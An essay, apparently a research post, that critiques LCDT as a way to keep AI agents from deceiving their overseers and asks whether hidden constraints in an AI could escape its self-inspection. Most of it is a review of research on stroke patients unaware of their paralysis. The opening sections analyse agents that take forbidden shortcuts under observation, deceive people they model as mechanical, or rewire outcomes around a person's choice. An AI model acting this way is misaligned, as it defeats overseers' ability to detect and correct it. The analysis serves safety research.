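An agent using *LCDT*, short for lonely causal decision theory, has accurate knowledge but falsely assumes, when it chooses, that its decision won't influence any other agent's. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) proposes this design as a way to build an agent that would never deceive its overseers. It modifies causal decision theory, in which an agent uses a diagram of causes and effects to work out what each action would bring about. Before an LCDT agent chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its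 own decision to any other agent's decision, including its own later ones. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed estimate, based on how likely it thought it was to take each action.

Suppose an agent under test can take a forbidden shortcut worth 1 or behave well and get 0, and that it automatically gains 4 more if the overseer then approves its release (these numbers are invented). The overseer approves 90% of agents that behave well and 10% of those that take the shortcut. An ordinary causal agent expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from behaving well and 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 from the shortcut, so it behaves well until its release. If an LCDT agent initially thinks it is equally likely to do either, it fixes the chance of approval at 50%. It then expects 2 from behaving well and 3 from the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut while the overseer is watching.

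Hubinger and Shimi want this result because it lets developers see the bad behaviour during testing and correct it. But an LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, since it assumes that asking will change nothing. They suggest using such agents mainly to simulate other systems, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

The agent can learn an accurate model of the world, in which its actions affect people, and it cuts those causal links only when it decides. In the discussion below the post, one participant argued that an agent able to build such a model would realise that the missing links belonged there. Hubinger replied that the agent should certainly know about them and "just shouldn't care about that". The agent might still not report its influence honestly. When it decides what to say, it assumes that its answers won't influence the listener, so it has no incentive either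 to lie about its influence or to tell the truth.

A commenter used an example to show how odd the resulting beliefs can be. An agent can either remark on the weather or burn a man's kite, and it initially gives itself a 10% chance of burning it. The man can fly the kite left or right only if it hasn't been burned. When the agent considers burning the kite, it has to keep its earlier estimate of the man's options, so it is sure that the kite has burned and also 90% sure that the man can fly it. The commenter concluded that the agent must either hold contradictory beliefs or believe that its actions do nothing.

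Another participant pointed out that the calculation would still run but would predict something strange, such as a man going through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. Hubinger accepted this incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a choice and doesn't affect its learning. The first commenter then suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would produce the same output anyway. Hubinger found this tolerable too, because developers would see it happen in training and adjust the agent. That answer works for mistakes that turn up in training but is less reassuring about harm to people in situations that the tests didn't include, since the agent gives no weight to harm that comes about only through other agents' decisions.

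The design also depends on a list of which parts of the world are agents. Hubinger and Shimi acknowledge that if the agent modelled a human as a set of mechanical parts, none of them an agent, it would have no objection to deceiving that human. A commenter imagined it reasoning that it could never influence a person, but had found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced the results it wanted. The agent can also get around the cut by leaving a person's decision alone and changing what follows from it. For example, if it secretly swaps the wiring of two buttons, it can let the person choose freely and still get the outcome it prefers.

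One participant doubted that LCDT would hold above some level of intelligence. The reply was that a more capable system would learn the concept of an agent better, and so would label people as agents more reliably. Both effects are plausible, because a system that understands people better can recognise them as agents and can also predict them as it would a machine. LCDT would last only if the system kept treating people as agents whenever it made a decision, and the decision rule alone can't ensure that.

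### Whether any agent can know itself completely

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Impossibility Results in AI* that every agent, whatever its design, has internal processes it is unaware of. By awareness they mean that the agent observes a process and has a predictive model of it. They assume that the agent has limited computing resources and that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them.

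The proof starts from the claim that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end. The proof then represents awareness with arrows, each running from a process to one it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process and the proof is finished. Otherwise, the proof takes a connected group of processes and treats it as one larger process. By the first step, this larger process can't be aware of itself, so the agent is unaware of it.

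Brcic and Yampolskiy call this a proof sketch, and the first step is open to challenge because a finite description can include itself. An example is this instruction: Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, quotation included. Programs that print their own code work in a similar way, and a commenter on Bensinger's post cited them as evidence that self-reference needs no special machinery. Such a program has a full description of its code, but not a forecast of everything it will do. A complete forecast is harder, because no program can correctly predict its next answer if it always gives the opposite of what it predicts.

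The regress also needn't be infinite if each model is simpler than what it models, as Brcic and Yampolskiy require. Suppose a process takes 1,000 steps, a summary of it takes 100, a summary of that takes 10, and a last one takes 1, for a total of 1,111 steps. If no process can take less than one step, the last summary can't have a simpler summary of its own. The conclusion therefore still holds for this chain, but the agent misses only one trivial step at the end.

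The chain could avoid even that gap if two processes watched each other. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops are possible. Their theorem follows easily if there are no loops, because a finite chain must end with a process that no other process watches. If there are loops, the theorem depends on treating the group as a further process that can't be aware of itself, and self-describing programs cast doubt on that step.

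Even a complete proof would be little use to someone trying to hide a constraint. The theorem guarantees that something goes unobserved, but it doesn't identify what, and a designer can't choose it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 internal processes and can monitor 999 of them. A constraint that affects one process stays hidden only if that is the process the agent isn't monitoring. The agent could also monitor a different set later, or ask another system to inspect the process it can't see. A steering vector or a filter on one subject is small compared with the whole agent, and an agent doesn't need a complete model of itself to find it.

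## Stroke patients who do not know they are paralysed

A stroke can paralyse one side of a person's body and leave the person unaware of it. Doctors call the paralysis *hemiplegia* and the unawareness *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. The paralysis is a much larger constraint than a steering vector or a filter on one subject. It affects patients every day, and doctors and relatives point it out to them. Nobody designed the condition, so it can't prove that developers could produce the same unawareness on purpose. But researchers have spent a century working out what has to fail before a person can miss something so obvious, and Izawa and colleagues named their study of compressed language models after anosognosia.

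### What patients say

*Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) describes a case that Joltrain published in 1924. A stroke paralysed the left side of a woman whose doctors already knew her well because she had diabetes and high blood pressure. She remembered falling and being unable to get up. "It is curious," she said, "it is as if I had been paralysed." Joltrain saw no other change in her mind, and she stayed unaware of the paralysis until she died 20 days later.

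The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word *anosognosia* in 1914, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease". His two patients had strokes in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body. When asked exactly what was wrong, one of them mentioned a backache and phlebitis (inflamed veins) but denied that she was paralysed. Babinski stressed that the condition can occur without confusion or hallucinations.

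Some patients also say that they have moved when they haven't. When asked to raise both arms, they raise the healthy one and insist that both are up. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) cites a study in which between a third and a half of patients made such claims, depending on whether the task required one arm or two. One man in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* couldn't understand why nobody helped him get up and walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he seized it with his right hand and shook it hard. A woman in the same study admitted that her arm was difficult to move, "but anyway I'm not left-handed".

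Other explanations are stranger. In 1942 the neurologist Josef Gerstmann described a woman who believed that a little girl was in bed with her and had slipped an arm into her sleeve. The arm and leg felt warm and heavy, and because they never moved, she concluded that the girl was always asleep. This is confabulation, but it uses a correct observation, because she had noticed that the arm never moved and had attributed this to someone else.

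General confusion may explain some cases. In 1949, Bender, Wortis and Gordon described ten unaware patients, all with severe intellectual impairment. But confusion can't explain every case, because Joltrain's patient and several others seemed to think as well as before. Unawareness can also be very selective. One 76-year-old woman knew that her memory was poor and her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was paralysed.

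### How common the condition is

Doctors usually diagnose the condition with an interview that becomes more and more direct. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, screened 337 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and studied the 58 who had a weak or paralysed left arm and were well enough for testing. They examined 50 of these about three days after the stroke:

| Score | When the patient acknowledges the problem | Share of patients |
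|---|---|---|
| 0 | In answer to a general question | 50% |
| 1 | After a specific question about the arm | 18% |
| 2 | After trying to move the arm and failing | 14% |
| 3 | Not even then | 18% |

Half of these patients were unaware of their paralysis if every score above 0 counts as unawareness. The figure falls to 32% if only scores of 2 and 3 count, as Vocat and colleagues prefer, and to 18% if only a score of 3 counts. The rate also depends on when patients are tested, because most recover their awareness within weeks. Unawareness may be even more common in the first hours. When the researchers later asked patients what the stroke had been like, only 35% described its onset accurately, although poor memory may explain some of this.

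*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) gives estimates that 13% to 58% of patients with right-hemisphere damage are unaware of their paralysis. Estimates for left-hemisphere damage range from 3.6% to 50%. Damage on that side often impairs language, making patients difficult to interview. In one group of 42 such patients, researchers had to exclude 22 from an interview, which identified 10% of the rest as unaware. A test that used drawings excluded only 12 and identified 40% of the rest. Many patients may therefore have seemed aware, or been left out of the count, only because doctors relied on what they could say.

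### Paralysis as something to discover

The neurologist David Levine proposed in 1990 that patients have to discover their paralysis. A paralysed arm doesn't necessarily feel different from a resting one, so people find out by trying to move it and seeing or feeling that it has stayed where it was. But a stroke may also damage *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are, and cause *neglect*, a failure to attend to one side of space. A patient with both problems gets little evidence of the paralysis, and a patient who is also confused may not put that evidence together.

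The results from Vocat and colleagues partly support Levine. Patients who had both lost proprioception and developed neglect were unaware of their paralysis more often than patients with one of these problems or neither. But a few patients with both problems knew they were paralysed, and a few without both did not, so the combination is neither necessary nor sufficient. Most unaware patients with neglect also still deny their weakness when a doctor moves the arm to the side they can attend to. Missing feedback can explain why patients don't discover the paralysis by themselves, but not why they deny it when someone shows them.

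### A predicted movement that nothing corrects

Other researchers start from how the brain controls movement. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will feel. A *comparator* then checks the prediction against sensory feedback, and a large mismatch produces an error signal. The feeling of having moved seems to depend mainly on the prediction. *The psychology of volition* describes an experiment in which people steered a cursor on a screen while the display misled them about the position of their hand. When the display was off by less than about 15 degrees, they corrected for it without noticing.

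Three accounts place the failure at different points in this process:

| Account | Intention to move | Information from the arm | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | May be intact | Intact |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Intact | Missing or neglected | Lacks the information it needs |
| Berti and colleagues | Intact | May be intact | Damaged |

According to Kenneth Heilman, a patient who forms no intention to move also makes no prediction of movement, so the comparator detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. The main evidence came from one man. When healthy people squeeze something with either hand, the chest muscles on both sides tighten. His did so when he used his good hand, but not when he tried to use the weak one. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) reports a doubt about this case, because the man could still squeeze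 a little with the weak hand and may not have had the condition.

Later experiments suggest that many patients do intend to move. Anna Berti's group asked an unaware patient to reach with her paralysed arm and recorded activity in the neck muscle that normally supports such a reach. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes an experiment in which another group asked patients to draw lines with the healthy hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand drew nothing, but the lines came out as ovals. The same distortion occurs when people actually draw with both hands, so the patients' brains were apparently planning the circles.

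In 2008, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested whether such plans produce the false experience of movement. They placed a realistic rubber hand where each patient's left hand would be, and the patients took it for their own. In the most important condition, the rubber hand stayed still and the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?" Four patients who were unaware of their paralysis were likely to say yes if they had just tried to move the hand themselves, but could correctly report that it had stayed still if they had expected the experimenter to move it. Four patients who knew they were paralysed did not claim movement in either case.

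The experiment had only four patients in each group, but it rules out a simple loss of information in those patients. They saw the same motionless hand in both conditions and could report it in one of them. Some information about the failure had reached the brain, but the intention to move prevented them from reporting it. This fits Berti's account better than Heilman's or Levine's.

The comparator might also be intact but too tolerant of error. When movements are always noisy, a real failure is harder to tell from an ordinary error. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (Preston and Newport, 2014) tested this idea on healthy people. After practising with unreliable visual feedback, they became worse at detecting errors in their own movements. Such noise would make a small deviation easy to miss, but an arm that doesn't move at all is a very large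 deviation.

A faulty comparator can explain why a patient believes that a paralysed arm has just moved, but not easily why the patient still believes the arm works that evening, after a fall, when they aren't trying to move it. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that something beyond the control of movement must also be impaired.

### A second failure, in checking beliefs

In 2005, Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart proposed that patients must have two impairments to be unaware of their paralysis. One produces a false experience or removes a true one, for instance through a faulty comparator or lost proprioception. The other stops the patient from rejecting the resulting belief. People who have lost an arm often feel a phantom arm, but they can still check that experience, so they look down and accept that the real arm is gone.

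A word game provides some evidence of the second impairment. In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) gave people a series of clues to a hidden word and asked them to guess the word and rate their confidence after each clue. If the clues were "it has hands", "you can hang it on a wall" and "it tells the time", someone might first guess "a person" but should drop that answer at the second clue. Unaware patients were too confident when they had few clues, and they often kept an answer that a new clue had ruled out. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain this. Everyone found the answer after the last clue, so the patients could change their minds but needed unusually strong evidence.

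The game has nothing to do with paralysis, so the problem seems to be general. But in the earlier study of 58 patients, those unaware of their paralysis were no worse than others at predicting how many words they could list in a minute. If they had trouble revising every belief, they should have misjudged this too. Perhaps the general weakness does little harm until a false experience gives the patient a false belief to hold on to. That would also explain how a patient can be wrong about a leg but right about an arm.

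### How a belief can survive repeated failures

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, a patient is 95% sure that her left arm works, which is odds of 19 to 1. She tries to lift it and it stays on the bed, which is 20 times as likely if the arm is paralysed as if it works. The odds fall to 19 to 20, so she should now be only about 49% sure.

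Suppose instead that neglect or a faulty comparator makes her treat the failure as weak evidence, only 2 to 1 against the arm. The odds fall to 19/2, and she is still about 90% sure. But she will fail again, and what happens next depends on whether she keeps what she learned:

| Failed attempts | Belief that the arm works, if the evidence accumulates | If she forgets each failure before the next |
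|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Discounting the evidence therefore only delays the discovery. A patient who fails several times a day would have serious doubts by evening. To stay confident, she must also lose most, though not all, of what she learns from each failure. If she loses half of her accumulated evidence between attempts, measured in doublings of the odds, the total never exceeds two doublings and her belief never falls below about 0.83. A chatbot that begins every conversation with no memory of earlier ones is like the patient who forgets everything.

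In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) asked 11 patients who were unaware of their paralysis to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could perform a two-handed task such as putting on gloves. The patients tried the task for up to a minute and rated how well they had done. Immediately afterwards, they rated how well they could do it now. Each patient did this once with the objects on the right and once with them on the left, the side that neglect affects.

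Most of the patients admitted that they had failed, whether the task was on the right or the left. After a task on the right, most also rated their present ability low. After a task on the left, only three stuck to what they had just observed, and most raised their rating again. They could report the failed attempt but didn't apply it when judging what they could do in general.

Kirsch and colleagues compared the final ratings with a formula in which neglect reduces the effect of new evidence:

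new rating = first rating + (observed result − first rating) / (1 + ν)

Here ν measures how severe the neglect is. If a patient's first rating is 8 and the observed result is 0, the new rating should be 0 when ν is 0, 4 when ν is 1, and 6 when ν is 3. The patients' ratings on the left did not differ detectably from the formula's predictions, but they did differ from those of a second formula that used the patients' confidence in place of neglect. With so few patients, failure to detect a difference is weak support for the formula. The change in the ratings is better evidence, although it also comes from a small group.

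### Damage to several networks

If two or more processes have to fail, damage in one place may not be enough. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans of 95 patients who were unaware of their paralysis with scans of 79 who knew about it. They looked for damaged areas and estimated which long-distance connections each stroke had cut.

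Three networks stood out. One helps to plan and monitor movement, another is involved in emotion and memory, and the third directs attention to important events. Damage to any one of them alone could not fully explain the condition. The best-fitting statistical model combined the cut connections in all three networks with damage to nearby areas, and it did much better than one based on age, the size of the damage, neglect and similar factors.

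This is by far the largest of these studies, and its results fit the idea that several things have to go wrong. Pacella and colleagues suggest that patients can't monitor the movement, don't treat the failure as important and don't revise what they believe about themselves. The scans can't confirm this, because they show where the damage is but not what the damaged tissue used to do, which the researchers inferred from other work on the same networks. They also estimated which connections were cut, based on the position of the damage. Most of the scans were CT, which shows less detail than MRI.

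There seems to be no single component of the brain whose loss makes a person unaware of paralysis without affecting anything else. The strokes that cause this unawareness are often large and tend to impair attention, sensation and emotion as well. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the condition in a machine.

### Knowledge that patients do not report

Some patients behave as though they know about the paralysis they deny. A patient may say she can walk, yet stay in bed. Others admit that they are paralysed and then try to get up. Psychologists call knowledge that appears only in behaviour or reaction times *implicit knowledge*, and have looked for it in several ways.

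In the 1990s the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran tested for implicit knowledge of the paralysis by letting patients choose between a one-handed task with a small reward and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger one. Someone who implicitly knew about the paralysis should have chosen the one-handed task. His unaware patients usually chose the two-handed task, struggled with it, and chose it again when he repeated the offer. This is evidence against implicit knowledge, at least of a kind that could guide a decision.

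The way a patient approaches a task may reveal more. A person lifting a loaded tray with one hand has to hold it under the middle, so a patient who holds it there is allowing for a useless arm. *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2010) compared 30 patients' ratings of their own abilities with an implicit measure of this sort. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that some patients who deny their paralysis adopt such strategies, or avoid tasks that need the paralysed arm.

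In a later test, 73 patients with brain damage saw pairs of drawings showing a one-handed task, such as combing hair, and a two-handed task, such as folding a sheet of paper. According to Beccherle and colleagues, the patients were as good as healthy people at judging which task was harder in general. When asked which they would find easier in their present condition, 31% gave distorted answers. Some patients also seemed unaware on this test but not on a standard questionnaire, or the other way round, so whether a patient seems aware can depend on the test.

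Reaction-time tests don't require the patient to make any decision about the arm. In 2007, Nardone and colleagues asked patients unaware of their paralysis to respond to a target while distracting words appeared. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, the patients were slower than healthy people when the words concerned paralysis but not when they were neutral. But healthy people are a poor comparison, because anyone who has just had a stroke might find such words upsetting.

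*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues, 2010) compared seven patients who were unaware of their paralysis with seven who were equally paralysed but knew it. The patients had to complete short sentences without using the word that came to mind automatically. In an invented example, "He could no longer lift his left ...", they would have to hold back "arm". Some sentences concerned paralysis, some concerned other unpleasant subjects, and some were neutral. Compared with the other unpleasant sentences, those about paralysis slowed the unaware patients more than the aware ones. Yet when the unaware patients rated how far the same sentences applied to them, they denied that the ones about paralysis did.

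Six of the seven unaware patients showed this pattern, so some information about the paralysis was evidently affecting how they handled the sentences. That information may have come from their doctors rather than from the arm itself. The doctors had been telling them that they were paralysed, and a sentence about paralysis might slow someone who remembers this and still thinks the doctors are wrong. The seventh patient showed no sign of implicit knowledge and had more damage to the outer layer of the brain, including areas that help to plan movement. That patient may have had no implicit knowledge left to detect, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

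Patients' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could walk in their present state, and many overrated themselves. Some of the same patients recognised the problem when the examiner asked, "If I were in your present state, how well could I walk?" Both answers depend on the same fact about the patient's legs, so these patients had the fact available but used it only when the question was about somebody else.

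### Whether patients are protecting themselves

If patients were pushing an unbearable fact out of their minds, we would expect them to have implicit knowledge of it. Babinski had already noticed that some of the patients who ignored their paralysis had feared it for years beforehand. In 1955 Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn proposed that the condition is a form of *motivated denial*, an unconscious defence against distress. They interviewed relatives and found that, before falling ill, unaware patients had more often dealt with trouble by denying it, as Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*.

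Several later studies failed to find any typical personality among these patients, and Vocat and colleagues found no relation between unawareness and optimism or mood. A more basic problem is that people paralysed by damage to the nerves outside the brain almost never deny their paralysis, though it can be just as disabling. If distress were enough to produce the condition, they should deny it too. The relatives' reports are also weak evidence, since people who know that a patient is now denying an illness may remember earlier denials more easily.

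A newer version combines motive with brain damage. In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, Gainotti (2026) supports a suggestion by Oliver Turnbull and Mark Solms that the stroke damages a system in the right hemisphere that regulates emotion. Patients would then deny the paralysis because they could no longer tolerate the feelings that come with it. This answers the objection about nerve damage, because nerve damage would leave that system intact. The suggestion is harder to reconcile with the 76-year-old woman who admitted that her memory was failing and her arm was paralysed, but not that her leg was, because all three ought to have been distressing.

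## How patients' unawareness of paralysis ends

Most patients who are unaware of their paralysis come to recognise it within weeks, often while the arm still doesn't move. Doctors have also ended the unawareness, for minutes or permanently, by pouring cold water into a patient's ear, playing back a video of the patient, or going over failed movements one at a time. Each method offers a clue to what was keeping the patient unaware. For example, if a patient becomes aware of the paralysis without receiving new information, the information was probably already in the brain.

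### Recovery over days and months

After their first examination, Vocat and colleagues saw patients again at about one week and after at least six months:

| Time after the stroke | Patients examined | Clearly unaware of the paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 32% |
| About 8 days | 44 | 18% |
| 6 months or more | 19 | 5% |

The last figure represents one patient out of 19, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%. Only 14 people took part in all three examinations, and the dropouts may have differed from those who stayed. Some patients had also regained the use of the arm, so they had little paralysis left to notice, but excluding them raises the last figure only to 7%.

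*The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports a New York study of 29 patients who were all unaware of their paralysis at the start. The researchers re-examined 22 of them within a week, and 15 of these acknowledged the paralysis. When asked to move the paralysed arm, four of the 15 still claimed they had done so. These four had corrected their belief about the paralysis, but the false experience of movement continued.

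The patients in Geneva and Lausanne whose awareness improved most in the first week also tended to improve most in their sense of where their limbs were, their sight on one side, their attention to the left, and their grasp of the date and place. The correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. The New York researchers, by contrast, found that neither neglect nor the severity of the stroke predicted who would still be unaware after a week. But they compared seven patients with 15, and a comparison that small could easily miss a modest effect.

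Recovering from neglect is not enough by itself to end unawareness of paralysis. *Good recovery in visual scanning in a patient with persistent anosognosia* (1992) describes a man, N.G., who remained anosognosic even though he learned in training to search the left side of space about as well as other patients with neglect.

Patients who were still unaware after a week had larger areas of brain damage, according to Vocat and colleagues, and the damage more often included regions that help to plan movement, store memories and respond to threats. The researchers suggest that in the first days, tissue around the dead area also stops working, and that many patients become aware when this tissue recovers. Damage to the memory regions might make a patient forget each failed attempt to move, so evidence of the paralysis would not accumulate.

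Repeated failure doesn't seem to explain why patients regain awareness. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate their ability at everyday tasks, such as opening a bottle, before and just after trying them. In the first days after the stroke, 69% overrated themselves before trying and 54% just after. A week after the stroke, the figures were 52% before and 53% after. By then the patients had lived with the paralysis for days, and one more attempt did almost nothing to correct those who still overrated themselves.

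### Cold water in the ear

An old test of balance called *caloric vestibular stimulation* can restore awareness. A doctor runs cold water into the ear canal for 10 to 20 seconds. The temperature change moves fluid in the balance organ of the inner ear, which sends the brain a false signal that the head is turning. The patient feels dizzy and the eyes flick from side to side. *Studies of caloric vestibular stimulation* (Miller and Ngo, 2007) explains that the signal mainly activates the opposite half of the brain, so water in the left ear stimulates the right hemisphere. *Caloric vestibular stimulation* (Bottini, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) adds that the balance system shares brain regions with touch and with how the brain represents the body.

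In 1987 Cappa and colleagues reported that pouring cold water into a patient's ear could briefly relieve both neglect and unawareness of paralysis. Shreeve (1995), in *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body*, describes a woman in her eighties who was a patient of one of those researchers, Edoardo Bisiach. She believed that her left arm belonged to her mother, who had left it behind in the bed. A few minutes after Bisiach poured cold water into her left ear, she said that the arm was her own. He repeated the procedure several times, and the effect lasted from 15 seconds to two hours. Each time, she went back to saying that the arm was her mother's.

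V. S. Ramachandran tried cold water on a 76-year-old woman, Mrs. M., who had been denying her paralysis and saying that her left hand was her son's. After the water, she agreed that the arm was hers and that it was paralysed. When Ramachandran asked how long it had been paralysed, she correctly said several days. Some hours later she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it. In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), Ramachandran describes her earlier admission as a "repressed" memory coming to the surface.

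The longest effect was in G.B., an ambidextrous patient with damage to the left hemisphere and paralysis on the right, whose case Ronchi, Rode and colleagues reported in 2013. G.B. scored 3 before the water, the worst score on a scale of 0 to 3, and 0 afterwards. Simioni and colleagues note that the improvement lasted two days.

### Blocked access or missing information

Cold water gives the brain no information about the arm and can't replace dead tissue. If a patient can report the paralysis a few minutes later, the brain must already have had most of what it needed. The stroke had apparently left a record of the paralysis in place but interrupted access to it. The best evidence is Mrs. M.'s answer that her arm had been paralysed for days. She could not have learned this in a few minutes, so she must have drawn on something her brain had stored while she was denying the paralysis.

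It is less clear what her brain had stored. She may have remembered her doctors' words rather than her own failed movements. She could also have just noticed the paralysis again and worked out how long it had lasted from the length of her hospital stay. Even then, she would have been using memories that had been available to her all week.

The water might also work by restoring missing information. *Temporary Remission of Left Hemianesthesia after Vestibular Stimulation* (1990) describes three patients with neglect who had lost feeling on the left side of the body. Cold water temporarily brought the feeling back. If the water let Mrs. M. feel and attend to her arm, she could have discovered the paralysis by trying to move it, as David Levine's theory would predict. But the researchers concluded that the numbness was partly a problem of access, because the water couldn't have repaired the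 patients' sense of touch. Signals from the skin had presumably been reaching the brain without reaching awareness. On this view, the water removes a block at an earlier stage, and the information was missing from some parts of the brain but not others.

A general increase in alertness is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped somewhat with all of a patient's problems. In *Vestibular Stimulation, Spatial Hemineglect and Dysphasia*, Vallar, Papagno and colleagues (1995) treated a patient who had both neglect and a severe language problem after damage to the left hemisphere. The treatment improved the neglect but not the language problem. G.B.'s awareness and neglect also improved, while every other problem, including difficulty with language, stayed the same.

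It is harder to rule out chance in patients who had the water treatment only once. Awareness can change within minutes without any treatment, so a doctor who asks about the paralysis before and after may only be seeing an ordinary fluctuation. Bisiach's patient is better evidence because, over several trials, she changed her answer after the water and then changed it back.

Mrs. M.'s relapse shows that patients can lose awareness of their paralysis even after putting it into words. She had said that her arm was paralysed, but by that evening she could neither remember saying so nor use it to correct herself. G.B. stayed aware for two days, far longer than the 10 to 15 minutes for which cold water usually relieves neglect. Perhaps G.B. remembered the discovery and Mrs. M. did not, but nobody tested this.

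### Seeing oneself from outside

In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed an unaware patient a video replay of the patient's attempts to move. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) reports that awareness returned at once and lasted. In 2015 Sahba Besharati and colleagues tried video replay on two more patients, one soon after a stroke and one long after. Both gradually became more aware over repeated viewings.

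These patients had been able to see their motionless arm every day, but the video showed it to them from outside, after the event, and when they weren't trying to move. The last difference may matter most, because Fotopoulou's earlier patients misjudged the rubber hand only when they had just tried to move it. The outside view may also help, as it did for some patients when Marcel asked them about an examiner in their condition. Three patients are too few to tell these explanations apart.

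Seeing paralysis from the outside doesn't help every patient recognise it. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* describes a test in which three women who were unaware of their own paralysis watched a man who could not move his left arm when told to. One said he was obviously paralysed, but the other two said he was moving the arm up and down. They weren't trying to move and the arm wasn't theirs, so neither a false prediction of movement nor a wish to protect themselves easily explains the mistake. For such patients, a video of themselves might be no more convincing than the sight of their own arm.

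### Learning from failed attempts

Kim and colleagues looked for every study since 2006 that had tried to treat unawareness of paralysis. They found nine, with 24 patients in all and no randomised trials:

| Method | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Video replay | 4 | One lasting recovery, two gradual improvements, one relapse |
| Practice with analysis of errors | 4 | Awareness improved |
| Negative emotion, induced in an experiment | 8 | Awareness improved |
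| Cold water in the ear | 1 | Awareness returned (G.B.) |
| Treatments designed for neglect | 6 | Temporary effect or none |
| Weak electrical current to the brain | 1 | Temporary effect |

In 2015, Valentina Moro and colleagues tested training by error, in which four patients attempted actions they could not carry out and then analysed what had gone wrong. Their strokes had happened long before, so they were unlikely to recover on their own during the training. They therefore provide better evidence of whether the training works than patients in the first days after a stroke, many of whom improve within a week regardless of treatment.

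Patients seem to learn very little from failures that are not analysed. Ramachandran's patients kept choosing the two-handed task, and Shreeve adds that they did not seem to remember their failures from one trial to the next. After several unsuccessful attempts to tie a shoelace, one of them told a student that she had done it "with both hands". Analysing each error may help because it makes the patient compare what she expected with what happened, before the memory fades. If so, the training prompts a comparison that a healthy brain makes automatically.

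Martina Gandola and colleagues applied the electrical current to an area that helps to plan movement and may also help to detect when a movement fails. The patient became aware of the paralysis only during the stimulation and only with open eyes. A result from one patient is no more than a hint that awareness requires both evidence of the paralysis and a working brain process, but it fits the idea that the stroke had damaged a comparator and that the current briefly got it working.

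Most treatments for neglect try to shift a patient's attention to the left, for instance with prism glasses that displace the whole visual scene. In one patient, the prisms improved the neglect but did not change the unawareness. Kim and colleagues conclude that analysing errors and watching oneself on video produce more lasting results than treatments for neglect. This is plausible, but the evidence that these two methods work comes from eight patients, one of whom relapsed.

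Criticism may also make patients more aware of their paralysis. In the experiment on emotion that Gainotti describes, patients heard comments such as "Well performed" or "This is wrong", and only the negative comments improved their awareness. One explanation is that patients had not been treating their mistakes as important, and the criticism drew their attention to those mistakes. The result is harder to explain if patients deny paralysis because they can't tolerate bad feelings, since making them feel worse ought to strengthen the denial.

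### Awareness that comes and goes

In 2024, Allum and colleagues described the man who relapsed after video treatment. The videos worked dramatically at first, and he recognised his paralysis. The discovery distressed him so much that after several sessions he tried to avoid watching any more, and his unawareness came back. Gainotti thinks this supports Turnbull and Solms's suggestion about emotion. That is a natural reading, but the man may have relapsed for a reason unrelated to his distress. Other patients who regain awareness become anxious or depressed, which Gainotti suggests may be a normal reaction to learning about a serious disability.

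Awareness can also vary within a day. Azouvi and Peskine's *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* describes patients who admit the weakness while a doctor demonstrates it and deny it again a few minutes later. In the New York study, ten patients who had claimed to move the paralysed arm repeated the test on another day, and six gave a different answer. So a single interview, before or after a treatment, is a poor measure of what a patient believes.

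Gainotti sets out three levels of unawareness that clinicians distinguish. At the most severe, a patient can't understand that he has the disability. At the second, he recognises it only when it causes a problem, such as dropping a cup. At the mildest, he isn't fully aware of the disability but can foresee some of the difficulties and plan around them. A patient who admits paralysis during a failed movement and denies it afterwards may therefore have moved from the first level to the second without becoming fully aware.

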